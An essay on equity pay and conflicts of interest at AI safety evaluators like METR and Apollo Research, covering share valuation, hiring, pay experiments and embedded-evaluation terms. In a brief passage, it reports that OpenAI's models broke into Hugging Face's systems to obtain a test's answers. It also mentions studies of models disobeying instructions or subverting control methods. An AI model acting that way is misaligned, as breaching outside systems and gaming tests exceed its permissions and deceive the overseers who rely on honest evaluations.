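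Reasonable people could disagree about the price in the best outcome. Suppose the researcher also sees a small chance that the company becomes worth $100 billion, and lowers the 80% chance of failure by the same amount. A 0.74% chance is enough to raise the expected sale value to $800 million and match the lab's pay. A company growing to that size would probably issue many more shares, so the real threshold is higher, perhaps 2% if dilution reaches 80%. That is still small, and nobody can estimate such chances well enough to tell 0.5% from 2%.

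People therefore disagree about equity partly because they disagree about how large the market for AI safety products could become. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn thinks it could rival the market for IT security. Someone who agrees, and who also thinks one small company could win much of that market, can defend a 1% chance of a $100 billion outcome. The chance would be near zero for someone who expects the labs to build their own monitoring tools.

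Anthropic is the obvious example for optimists, but it justifies adding only a small chance of a huge result to the calculation, which the formula already allows. Its founders cared about safety, it is only five years old, and its early staff accepted shares in a small private company that later multiplied in value many times. However, Anthropic builds frontier models, a far bigger business than testing or monitoring them. It is also easy to remember because it succeeded, while articles about new millionaires leave out the employees of failed start-ups.

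A fall in lab share prices would also narrow the gap. Cameron quotes Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, who said Anthropic must now grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything", and David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs, who called its business model "terribly unprofitable". If the price halved after a researcher joined, the $500,000 a year would become $250,000, and the small company would need an expected sale value of $400 million to match it, still six times the value in the example. The lab's employee can also limit the loss by selling shares as they vest, which an employee of the small company usually cannot do. A slump in AI shares would probably hurt the small company's prospects too.

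All of this assumes that the two jobs pay the same salary. If the small company pays less in cash, as Apollo appears to, its shares must make up that difference first. The example grant, worth $41,000 a year, would cover a salary cut of about 10% for someone who could earn $400,000 at METR.

### Why the shares are worth less to an employee than the formula suggests

The figure of $41,000 depends on two assumptions that are false in most start-ups: that the researcher's shares are equal to everyone else's, and that a dollar in the distant future is worth as much as a dollar now.

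Investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Suppose the company in the example has raised $80 million by the time of the sale, and investors own half of it. If it sells for $1 billion, investors get more by taking their half, so their priority makes no difference. If it sells for $100 million, they take back their $80 million first, leaving $20 million for the founders and staff. The researcher then receives $100,000, instead of the $250,000 they would have received if every share were paid the same amount. Accounting for this priority lowers the expected value of the grant from $41,000 to $35,000 a year. In a sale for $80 million or less, staff would get nothing.

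Options would be worth less than shares. If the researcher received 50,000 options with an exercise price of $4 each, exercising them all would cost $200,000. A $1 billion sale would then bring a gain of $2.3 million rather than $2.5 million, and a $100 million sale a gain of $50,000 rather than $250,000. The options' expected value is about $31,000 a year before accounting for investors' priority. With that priority, a $100 million sale leaves ordinary shares worth $2 each, less than the exercise price, so the options are worthless in that case and their expected value falls to about $29,000 a year.

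Leaving the company can be expensive too. American start-ups commonly give former employees about 90 days to exercise their vested options. A researcher who left after two years would have 25,000 of them and would need $100,000 to buy the shares. The researcher might also owe tax on the purchase and be unable to sell the shares to cover it. Many people in that position have to let the options lapse. A lab employee whose shares trade on an exchange can sell some of them to pay the tax.

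Waiting for a sale also lowers the shares' value. If the sale comes in seven years and the researcher discounts future money at 10% a year, $41,000 is worth about $21,000 today. This discount doesn't apply to lab shares that can be sold as soon as they vest.

Shares are also riskier for an employee than for an investor. An investor can spread money across fifty start-ups, so that gains on some offset losses on others. An employee with a large share grant relies on the same company for both salary and savings. In *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, Hall and Murphy (2002) calculated how much cash a risk-averse executive would accept in exchange for options that the executive could not sell or insure against a fall, and found that it was often well below what the options cost the company's shareholders. The executives in their model worked for listed companies, whose shares are much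 safer than a start-up's.

The same method works for the invented grant. Economists often describe a cautious person by rating each possible level of wealth W at −1/W, so that each extra dollar matters less as the person gets richer. Suppose the researcher has $1 million in savings. The grant leaves her with $3.5 million in the best case, $1.25 million in the middle case and $1 million if the shares fail. In millions of dollars, the average of 1/W is:

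5% ÷ 3.5 + 15% ÷ 1.25 + 80% ÷ 1 = 0.934

Guaranteed wealth of $1.07 million (1 ÷ 0.934) has the same rating. She would therefore accept $70,000 in cash in place of the whole grant. That is about $18,000 a year, less than half the $41,000 that the formula gives.

Caution reduces the value of a possible huge success even more. The 0.74% chance of a $100 billion sale added about $460,000 a year to the grant's average value, but it adds only about $2,000 a year to what the grant is worth to the cautious researcher. Few people would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for a 1-in-136 chance of $250 million.

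This objection applies much less to recruits who plan to give nearly all of a windfall to charity, and such people are unusually common in AI safety. They have good reason to care about the average payoff, because the hundredth million donated may do almost as much good as the first. They could rationally prefer the start-up's shares if they believed in the $100 billion outcome. But they might equally sell their lab shares as they vest and donate the proceeds immediately, with the lab's matching money added.

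### Why start-ups pay in shares anyway

Many companies give shares to all their employees, even though employees have good reasons to discount them. Shares give most staff little financial incentive to work harder, although that is the usual explanation for the practice. If a researcher who owns 0.25% of a company raises its value by $100,000, her shares gain $250.

Oyer and Schaefer (2005) tested this explanation against two others in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* They compared the size of option grants to middle managers with what each explanation predicts. They rejected the idea that companies give options widely to motivate staff, because the extra effort would be worth too little to justify the risk employees bear. Their evidence better fitted the other two explanations, which are that options help a company keep its staff and that they attract people who are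 optimistic about its future.

The argument that shares help keep staff has some force in AI. When the industry booms, labs raise their offers, but shares in a company that sells safety tools probably rise too. An employee with two years of vesting left then has more to lose by leaving, and the company doesn't have to renegotiate anyone's pay. A nonprofit has to raise salaries each time market pay rises, as METR did. But the shares have to rise a lot to matter. Even if the example grant tripled in value, it would be worth only about $122,000 a year.

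The best reply to the calculations above is that a company only needs to find the few researchers who are optimistic enough to value its shares highly. Suppose one candidate puts the chance of a $1 billion sale at 20%, where most people would say 5%. To her the grant is worth $134,000 a year. If she accepts a salary $80,000 lower because of it, she believes she has gained $54,000 a year, and the company has saved $80,000 in cash by giving her shares that most people would value at $41,000. A small company that needs only ten researchers may find enough people like her.

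Even she would fall well short of $500,000 a year. She would also have to be optimistic about this company in particular, because people who expect AI to transform the economy tend to think that lab shares will rise too, which makes the lab's offer look better as well. The start-up's offer is better only for recruits who think that safety products are badly undervalued compared with the models themselves. A founder like Hobbhahn is probably one of these people, but they are a small part of an already small field.

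Some of the optimism may also be mistaken. In *Equity Illusions*, Yifat Aran and Raviv Murciano-Goroff found that many employees misunderstand the start-up equity they are getting. An offer letter can easily encourage this if it states that 0.5% of a $40 million company is worth $200,000. That figure values the recruit's ordinary shares at the price of investors' preferred shares, which have different rights. If she then assumes she will still own 0.5% when the company sells for $1 billion, she will expect $5 million, twice what she would receive after dilution. She may also overlook how unlikely such a sale is.

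An employer can profit from such misunderstandings for a while, but a safety organization has more to lose from them than most. Its staff tend to know each other and talk about pay, and its reputation depends on giving honest estimates of uncertain things. It could avoid the problem by showing recruits the number of shares outstanding, the investors' priority and a few possible sale prices, so that they can work out what their shares might be worth. Recruiting with shares would then save the organization less money.

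Equity looks more useful when the rival employer is another small safety organization. If two London employers each pay £150,000 and only one is a company, the example grant adds about £31,000 a year in expected value to the company's offer, a fifth of the salary. Even the cautious researcher would value it at £13,000. That could easily settle a choice between two otherwise similar jobs, but it does not bring anyone new into the field if the person would otherwise have worked at the nonprofit.

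A nonprofit with generous donors can close more of the gap with cash than a small company can with shares. METR, which has had trouble hiring researchers, raised the top of its advertised pay range by $227,000 between April 2025 and June 2026. That increase is more than five times the yearly value of the example grant, and researchers can spend it without waiting for anyone to buy the organization. The same increase for ten people would cost $2.3 million a year. That is a lot for most safety nonprofits to raise, but it is less than the roughly $3 million in salary and shares that OpenAI gave its average London employee in 2025.

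## Whether better pay brings in safety researchers

By the summer of 2026, METR was advertising pay of up to $503,000 a year and still could not find enough researchers. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that she wanted a team many times larger than its 35 people. She said METR could raise the money, but a shortage of talent held it back. The financial news site 金融界 reported the interview in Chinese in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

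In an undated fundraising note for METR, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited recruiting to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". The note is probably from 2025 and almost certainly predates the interview, because METR was then willing to accept donations from individual lab employees, and by August 2026 it refused them.

METR seems to have eased its money problem without solving its hiring problem. This could mean that pay was never what kept researchers away, or that researchers care a great deal about pay but want equity, which a nonprofit cannot give them.

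### Two readings of METR's shortage

Barnes's remark is weaker evidence for the first reading than it sounds. She presumably meant that METR could raise enough to hire more people at its current rates, not that it could close the gap of $2.6 million a year between the top of its pay range and average pay at OpenAI's London office.

Raising pay to attract recruits also means spending more on existing staff, who will usually expect the same raise. Suppose METR could attract ten more researchers by paying everyone an extra $500,000 a year. With 45 staff, the raise would cost $22.5 million a year, or $2.25 million per recruit, on top of the recruits' ordinary salaries. A charity could reasonably decide against this and still truthfully say that it was short of talent rather than money.

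Equity doesn't avoid this problem, since four-year grants of that size for 45 people would exceed the hypothetical company's entire $40 million value.

METR's job advertisements suggest that it thinks pay still matters. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post hostile to METR, quotes a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating computer intrusions. METR posted the job within weeks of Barnes's interview. People with this skill have well-paid alternatives in ordinary security work, so the range may be a poor guide to the market for safety researchers, but an employer who believed that money made no difference would not have offered that much.

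The second reading, that cash cannot replace equity, is more plausible for shares in a private lab than for listed shares. Someone who receives $500,000 in cash can buy $500,000 of listed shares with it, so the cash should be at least as attractive as the shares. Most people cannot buy shares in a private lab, and an employee who expects their price to triple may well prefer them to a larger sum in cash. In August 2026, three current and two former Google DeepMind employees gave Fortune (2026) their explanations for a run of departures. One was the attraction of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race.

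These people already worked for a company that pays in shares. The chance of a large rise in the share price attracted them. METR could not have offered that in any form, and a small company can offer it only with a high chance of failure. Anthropic's listing in November weakens the attraction because anyone can now buy its stock, although an evaluator would have good reason to object if its staff did so. If private lab stock was a large part of METR's problem, hiring people whom Anthropic also wants should become somewhat easier in 2027.

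A third explanation is that very few people can do the work. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff the outside auditors that lawmakers want. A bill in Massachusetts would require an annual compliance audit of AI companies and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Training more people may take longer than legislators expect.

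Chris Painter, METR's president, is more hopeful. He told Business Insider that the field could grow very quickly once the industry agreed on standards or a government set clear rules, and that more lab employees might then join METR. 金融界 adds that METR's salaries are close to the labs' but don't include stock. Painter and Irwin could both be right, because most of the people with the needed skills already work at labs. An evaluator can hire them faster than anyone can train newcomers, but each hire takes someone from another employer, quite possibly from a lab's own safety team.

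This also helps explain why Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn saw a surplus of good applicants in 2023 while METR sees a shortage now. Hobbhahn was counting capable people whom an employer might still have to train. METR's fundraising note describes a need for staff who "might otherwise work at frontier AI labs", because the labs' arguments about their models' safety increasingly depend on details of training that outsiders struggle to judge. An organization can have hundreds of promising applicants but only a dozen who could do that job next month. Better pay would help it compete for those dozen, but it needs mentors and time to develop the others.

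The best evidence would be a list of the people who turned down METR and the jobs they took instead. If most went to labs and said an offer with equity would have changed their minds, the argument for shares would be strong. It would be much weaker if METR had rejected most of its applicants itself. METR has not published such a list, and it may not know the answers, since candidates do not always tell employers their real reasons.

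### What else draws researchers to labs

Pay is only one of the advantages labs have. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other universities. They point out that people inside the labs use models months ahead of those available to the public. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher gets 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labor. A researcher who joins a nonprofit gives up some of these advantages as well as pay. Shares would not replace them, but an access agreement with a lab might. According to Irwin, an arrangement announced in October will give six METR staff the kind of access employees have.

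Labs also compete on mission. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, left in 2024 over the company's priorities and joined Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) described as the main beneficiary of such concerns. A researcher who thinks Anthropic's safety team does as much good as METR doesn't have to give up equity to follow their conscience. This makes it hard for any organization to rely on its mission to make up for lower pay.

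Start-ups with far more valuable equity than a safety company have also had trouble keeping people. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is one of the "neo labs", young companies that have raised very large sums to build their own models. Fortune (2026) reported in January that neo labs could offer founding staff equity that might one day be worth billions, but could not pay many employees as much cash as Google, OpenAI and Meta did. It suggested that employees might also see their options as riskier.

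By August, four of Thinking Machines' co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The fourth, Lilian Weng, said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. She was then reported to be returning to OpenAI. Her case shows that even a founder's stake may count for little once someone wants a different job, and a researcher with 0.5% of a safety company would have much less to lose by leaving. It doesn't prove that start-up equity is unattractive, because her explanation had nothing to do with pay.

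### The moves of autumn 2026

Several researchers moved in the opposite direction soon after Barnes's interview. Joe Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels had been a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Both left for METR to investigate cases of AI systems disobeying instructions, as International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported on 11 September. Ryan Greenblatt also joined METR from Redwood Research that autumn.

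Greenblatt's move has little bearing on equity. He came from Redwood, another safety nonprofit, so he had no shares in his employer to give up, and his move added nobody to the field. Benton and Engels are better evidence because they left employers that pay partly in stock.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained his decision without mentioning pay. He thinks that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety, and that politicians will not act while no one outside the companies can see the most advanced systems. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible. On this account, METR offered him an independence that no lab could, and a higher salary from Anthropic would not have changed that.

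The amount of money Benton and Engels gave up is not public. Benton left at the end of August, about twelve weeks before Anthropic's listing, so any vested shares he kept may since have become very valuable. Engels had probably built up less. He was a PhD student before he joined Google DeepMind, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Alphabet's shares were also easy to sell throughout his time there, so he did not have to wait for a stock exchange listing.

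Jacob Coxon's sacrifice was clearer. He resigned from Anthropic in September over the dangers of AI, in a post that had more than 115 million views within days. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their stock vests, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said.

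Nobody has published the size of Coxon's grant. Anthropic's recorded share pay averaged about $800,000 per employee a year, so six months of an average grant would be worth about $400,000, and a researcher's could easily be larger. He would have received it if he had stayed two more months, until around the time of the listing. Giving up that much is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but poor evidence about recruitment to nonprofits, because he was leaving a lab and did not say he had taken a lower-paid job elsewhere. He also still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the loss easier to bear.

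A few cases like these disprove the claim that researchers will never work without equity, but they don't show how many more would come if a safety organization offered it. People who leave a lab on principle have a reason to announce it, and reporters have a reason to write about them, so their cases are easier to find than those of researchers who consider METR and then stay at Anthropic for the stock. According to 金融界, more than 1,300 lab employees signed an open letter in July warning that AI might be developing faster than people can control. If 35 of them, fewer than 3%, had moved to METR, its staff would have doubled.

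Plenty of people have also moved from nonprofits to AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, had come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Fabien Roger went to Anthropic from Redwood. Equity could explain such moves, but access to models and Anthropic's safety reputation could explain them equally well. Benton wrote that Hubinger had worked on risks from AI for almost a decade, since long before people were getting rich from language models.

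The timing also makes it hard to tell how much METR's pay rise helped its hiring. Its advertised salary range had reached $503,000 by June, and the departures that made the news came in late August and September. In between, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Benton cited the incident as a sign of worse to come. Fear may have led more people to join METR that autumn than the pay rise did, though the higher salary probably made the decision easier for those who needed the money.

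### Lab shares as savings for nonprofit work

Vested equity can help someone afford to take a nonprofit job. A person who leaves Anthropic with $5 million after tax could spend 4% of it, or $200,000, each year and have a good chance of never running out. With a METR salary as well, they would live very comfortably without more equity.

The rule used earlier for the cautious researcher, which rates wealth W at −1/W, shows how quickly the pull of new shares weakens. Take an offer of $2 million in lab shares over four years, and measure W in millions of dollars:

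- A researcher with $1 million would go from 1 to 3, a gain of 1/1 − 1/3 = 0.667.
- A researcher with $10 million would go from 10 to 12, a gain of 1/10 − 1/12 = 0.017.

Turning down the same shares matters one-fortieth as much to the richer researcher. Up to 2,800 Anthropic employees hold more than $10 million, according to estimates reported after the company's listing. Most are not safety researchers, but even a few dozen safety researchers among them would be a large pool of potential recruits for an organization of METR's size.

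Unvested shares encourage employees to stay, since leaving means losing them. Anthropic's staff also had good reason to stay until they could sell. They can sell more once the company reports its results for 2026, so if this account is right, more of them should leave for nonprofits during 2027. Some will retire or start companies instead. Jeff Dean presumably did not need a salary when he left Google in August after 27 years, and Fortune reported that he and several colleagues left to launch a start-up.

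This makes equity in a safety organization most relevant to recruits who have never worked at a lab. A new PhD graduate with student debt and no savings gives up a lot of pay by choosing METR over OpenAI. But the same graduate can least afford to be paid in shares that may end up worthless, and would usually do better with a higher salary.

Apollo Research is a natural case to study, because it changed from a nonprofit to a company and added equity to its job offers at about the same time. It has not published how many people applied or accepted offers before and after the change. Those figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because Apollo also took investors' money, started a product team and began hiring for different work, and any of these could have changed who applied. A rise in applications in 2026 might also reflect only general alarm about AI.

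### Experiments on pay and public spirit

For two decades, economists have studied the closely related question of whether an employer with a mission should pay more, given that higher pay might attract people who care only about the money. Most of this research looks at government and charity jobs.

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, built the standard model. A worker chooses an effort level e, which is also the chance that a project succeeds, and effort costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. The worker receives a bonus b for a success and also gains satisfaction θ from it if he or she shares the employer's mission. The worker's best choice is

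**e = b + θ**

and, if the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is

**b = (π − θ) ÷ 2**

Suppose a successful project is worth $800,000 to the employer, who pays a bonus only if the project succeeds. A worker who cares nothing for the mission (θ = 0) is offered a $400,000 bonus and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who cares about the mission (θ = 0.4, or $400,000) is offered a $200,000 bonus and succeeds 60% of the time. After paying the bonus, the employer gains $160,000 on average from the first worker and $360,000 from the second. When employers compete for staff, workers therefore tend to join employers whose mission they share, and those employers can rely less on bonuses.

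Suppose a lab offers $500,000 a year more than the evaluator's basic salary, after allowing for effort. To match this for the committed worker, the evaluator must offer a $600,000 bonus, which still leaves it $200,000 of the project's value. Any package that satisfied the other worker would cost more than the project was worth. The evaluator can compete for people who believe in its work, but it has to pay them far more than it would if the lab did not exist.

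If the committed worker would get the same satisfaction from succeeding on the lab's own safety team, the lab's offer could be worth as much as $900,000, and the evaluator would have to pay $1 million for work worth $800,000. Whether the evaluator can afford to hire the researcher in this example depends on which job the researcher thinks does more good. Benton thinks METR does something the labs cannot do for themselves, and people who agree with him are much cheaper for METR to recruit.

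The model takes each worker's motivation as given and assumes that employers can see it. In practice, employers have to judge motivation from applications, and a higher salary could change who applies. Three field experiments tested whether it does.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring about 350 development agents for poor municipalities. The programme advertised the jobs at 106 recruitment sites, and a lottery determined whether each site offered 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored higher on intelligence tests, had better-paid previous jobs and were at least as inclined towards public service. Successful candidates were about 15 percentage points more likely to accept an offer at the higher salary. A 1% increase in pay raised the number of people the programme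 could hire by about 2%.

If that ratio held for METR, its 80% pay rise would have more than tripled the number of suitable people willing to work there. But the ratio applies only when other employers' pay stays the same. Average pay at OpenAI's London office roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so METR may have raised its salaries by 80% and still fallen further behind. This could explain the shortage even if researchers respond to pay as strongly as the Mexican applicants did.

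*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that advertising higher pay can discourage some of the best candidates from applying. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting health promoters in rural Uganda, a job new to the villages involved. The promoters would earn money by selling health products, so their income was uncertain. Deserranno varied which part of the likely range of earnings the advertisement mentioned, making the job appear more lucrative in some villages than in others. The more lucrative version drew more applicants and made the vacancy easier to fill. But people also took it as a sign that the job did less for the community, and the most public-spirited people, who stayed longest and performed best, were less likely to apply.

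Of the three experiments, this one has the most worrying implication for equity. An offer of shares suggests to applicants that someone expects the organization to become valuable, and people like Benton, who want to work outside the race for profit, might lose interest. METR has a well-established reputation, which a new safety company lacks, so a change in its pay would probably alter people's view of it less than the advertisements did in Uganda.

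Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee (2020) reached a more encouraging result in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* Zambia was creating a new community health worker job in 48 districts. Recruitment posters stressed the chance of a civil service career in half of the districts and service to the community in the other half. Everyone hired got the same job on the same terms, so any later difference in performance came from who applied and who was chosen.

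The career posters did attract less public-spirited applicants on average, but the difference came from the less talented applicants. Talented applicants were as public-spirited as those in the other districts, and the selection panels mostly hired from this group. Health workers recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by 25%.

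The result in Zambia depended on the panels picking the right people from a mixed pool. Low pay partly screens a nonprofit's applicants, because those who mainly want money go elsewhere. A safety company that offers equity has to judge motivation in other ways, such as by looking at what a candidate has published or worked on for little money. This is easier for someone with Hubinger's history than for a recent graduate.

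All three experiments took place in poorer countries and involved jobs that paid a tiny fraction of a lab salary. The raise in Mexico was a third, whereas a lab may offer several times what a nonprofit does. The applicants were also choosing among ordinary local jobs, and none of the other employers claimed to have the same mission. The findings that carry over best are that higher pay does not necessarily drive out public spirit, and that the way an employer presents the pay can matter as much as the amount.

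None of the three studies tested equity. The career prospects in Zambia came closest, because they were a reward that might arrive years later, but they did not depend on the employer making a profit. A safety company could run a better test by advertising the same job with shares in half of its advertisements and extra salary of equal cost in the other half, then comparing who applied and who accepted. At one or two hires a month, this would take years. Letting each recruit choose between the shares and, say, an extra $30,000 a year would be quicker, and would at least show whether the people who join want the equity.

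## How shares in an evaluator affect its judgement of paying labs

Shares may help an evaluator hire, but they also make its staff part-owners of a business whose customers are the labs they judge. A harsh report could drive away a customer and lower the value of its writers' shares. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a private interest that could bias a judgement other people rely on.

The conflict of interest can matter even when nobody lies. An evaluator decides which tests to run, how hard to push a model towards misbehaving, and whether to describe the result as alarming or merely notable. Honest people can disagree about these choices, and someone who would lose money from the harsher one may gradually find the milder one more reasonable.

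### What one lost client costs each person

Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one lab, and investors value the company at 15 times its revenue, or $150 million. If the lab dislikes a report and leaves, revenue falls to $6 million and the company's value to $90 million. Losing a contract worth $4 million a year reduces the company's value by $60 million because the share price also reflected the fees investors expected in later years.

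If the company's value falls by $60 million, a researcher who owns 0.5% loses $300,000, and a founder who owns 15% loses $9 million. An employee paid only a salary risks only her job, and losing it costs her $50,000 if she earns $200,000 a year and takes three months to find another. The researcher with shares could also lose a job.

The loss could be larger. A company that has just lost its biggest client looks riskier, so investors might now pay only 10 times revenue. The company would then be worth $60 million, and the researcher would have lost $450,000.

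But a lab will not leave over every criticism. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the lab by 20 percentage points, its expected cost is $60,000 for the researcher and $1.8 million for the founder. Many researchers would accept the $60,000 cost to publish what they believe. The founder has far more to lose, and usually also decides which contracts to sign and approves the final wording of reports. Small grants to researchers therefore probably add less to the conflict than founders' stakes do, and founders have stakes in any evaluator that becomes a company, even one that never gives researchers shares.

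A nonprofit that charged labs the same fees would also lose 40% of its income if the lab left, and might have to dismiss 40% of its staff. Its director would therefore think hard before upsetting the lab, but nobody there would personally lose $9 million.

Recusal, or taking a person with a conflict of interest off the affected work, is the usual remedy but doesn't help much here. Everyone who owns shares in the evaluator has the same conflict, and taking them all off the work might leave nobody to do it.

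Shares could also lead an evaluator to judge labs too harshly. Companies are more likely to buy the monitoring tools that Apollo Research is building if they think AI agents are dangerous. An alarming report about one lab's models could therefore lose Apollo that lab as a client but bring in customers elsewhere. Leniency still seems more likely, because the lab's fees are certain and immediate, while the effect of one report on sales of monitoring tools is uncertain and delayed.

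### When a good reputation is worth more than a client

Defenders of for-profit evaluators reasonably reply that the owners have more reason than anyone to protect the company's reputation. An evaluator sells credibility, and a lab gains nothing from a clean report if nobody believes it.

The same example shows when this reply works. Suppose that a lenient report would keep the lab as a client, preserving $60 million of value, but that exposure of the leniency would destroy $75 million, half of what the company is worth. If p is the chance of exposure, leniency pays only when

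**p × $75 million < $60 million**

which means when p is below 80%. The table shows how much a shareholder can expect to gain from leniency at different chances of exposure.

| Chance of exposure | Researcher with 0.5% | Founder with 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $225,000 gain | $6.75 million gain |
| 50% | $112,500 gain | $3.4 million gain |
| 80% | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |
| 100% | $75,000 loss | $2.25 million loss |

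Shares give an evaluator more reason to be lenient if the leniency is unlikely to be exposed, and more reason to be strict if exposure is nearly certain, than a salaried colleague whose only stake in the company's reputation is their job. A larger stake increases the gain from leniency and the loss from exposure in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how likely exposure must be for the two to balance.

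An 80% chance of exposure would require outsiders to catch four out of five lenient reports, which is a lot to ask. The threshold is that high because the example assumes that an honest report would certainly lose the client. If the lab would leave only one time in five, leniency would save $12 million on average rather than $60 million, and would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below 16%. Spreading revenue across many clients also lowers the threshold. If the lab brought in $1 million a year rather than $4 million, the threshold would fall from 80% to 20%, even if an honest report were sure to drive the lab away.

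The reply is weaker if exposure is delayed. If exposure comes five years later and the owners discount future money at 10% a year, a loss of $75 million is worth about $47 million today. That is less than the $60 million saved, so leniency would pay even if exposure were certain. Owners who can sell their shares before then might avoid the loss altogether. Staff of a small private company often cannot sell for years, which is usually a drawback of shares but is an advantage here because it makes staff bear the long-term results of what they publish.

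The reply depends most on whether outsiders can check the evaluator's work. Once a lab releases a model, many researchers can test it and may notice that an evaluator missed something obvious. They cannot do this for an unreleased model or for training records that never leave the lab. They may also be unable to tell leniency from an honest mistake, since an evaluator that reports no sign of deception could have run sensible tests and been unlucky.

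Fixing the questions beforehand can leave less room for leniency. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publicly report the result. A verdict on a stated claim is harder to soften than a general description of a model's behavior. A lab could also let two evaluators examine the same claim separately, which would raise the chance of exposing a lenient evaluator without publishing any secrets.

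### Apollo inside OpenAI and METR inside Anthropic

In an embedded evaluation, outside staff work temporarily inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to allow this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. By November, a company was evaluating one lab and a nonprofit was evaluating the other, so the terms of the two evaluations can be compared.

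Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them during training, testing or use inside the company. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

OpenAI provides the tools and computing. It probably also pays Apollo for the work, since Apollo cited growing demand for its evaluations as a reason for becoming a company.

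*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

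If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of OpenAI's evaluators could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

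METR's arrangement with Anthropic began in October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

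METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

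Donors appear to pay for METR's side of the work. METR (2026) disclosed that it was not paid for an earlier evaluation of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and that Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. If the embedded work is unpaid too, Anthropic could not threaten METR's budget by cancelling a contract.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company | Nonprofit |
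| Staff inside the lab | Six, for four months | Six, since October 2026 |
| Who pays the evaluator | Probably OpenAI | Apparently donors |
| What the lab provides | Models, records, tools and computing | Equipment, workspace and internal tools |
| Who may redact | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed | Anthropic can require removals in set categories |
| Shares in the evaluator | Yes, Apollo offers them to recruits | None exist |

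Staff might also own shares in the lab they evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold such equity. OpenAI's protocols for its evaluators also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, and Apollo has its own policy on them. These policies don't affect an Apollo researcher's shares in Apollo, whose value depends partly on Apollo keeping OpenAI as a client.

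METR and Apollo work with different labs, so METR's wider access should not be credited to its being a nonprofit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* offers a fairer comparison with Apollo. Transluce is a nonprofit and is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing and workspace. Even so, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on its requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it has six weeks, while Apollo has four months. These restrictions therefore seem to come from OpenAI, and an evaluator would not escape them by refusing fees or shares.

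### Pressures that affect nonprofits as well

Apollo and METR both need the labs' permission to do their work. An evaluator that loses access to a lab has little left to report about it, and its staff may lose the work they joined to do. Anthropic compares its arrangement with that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank cannot remove a government examiner for writing something it dislikes.

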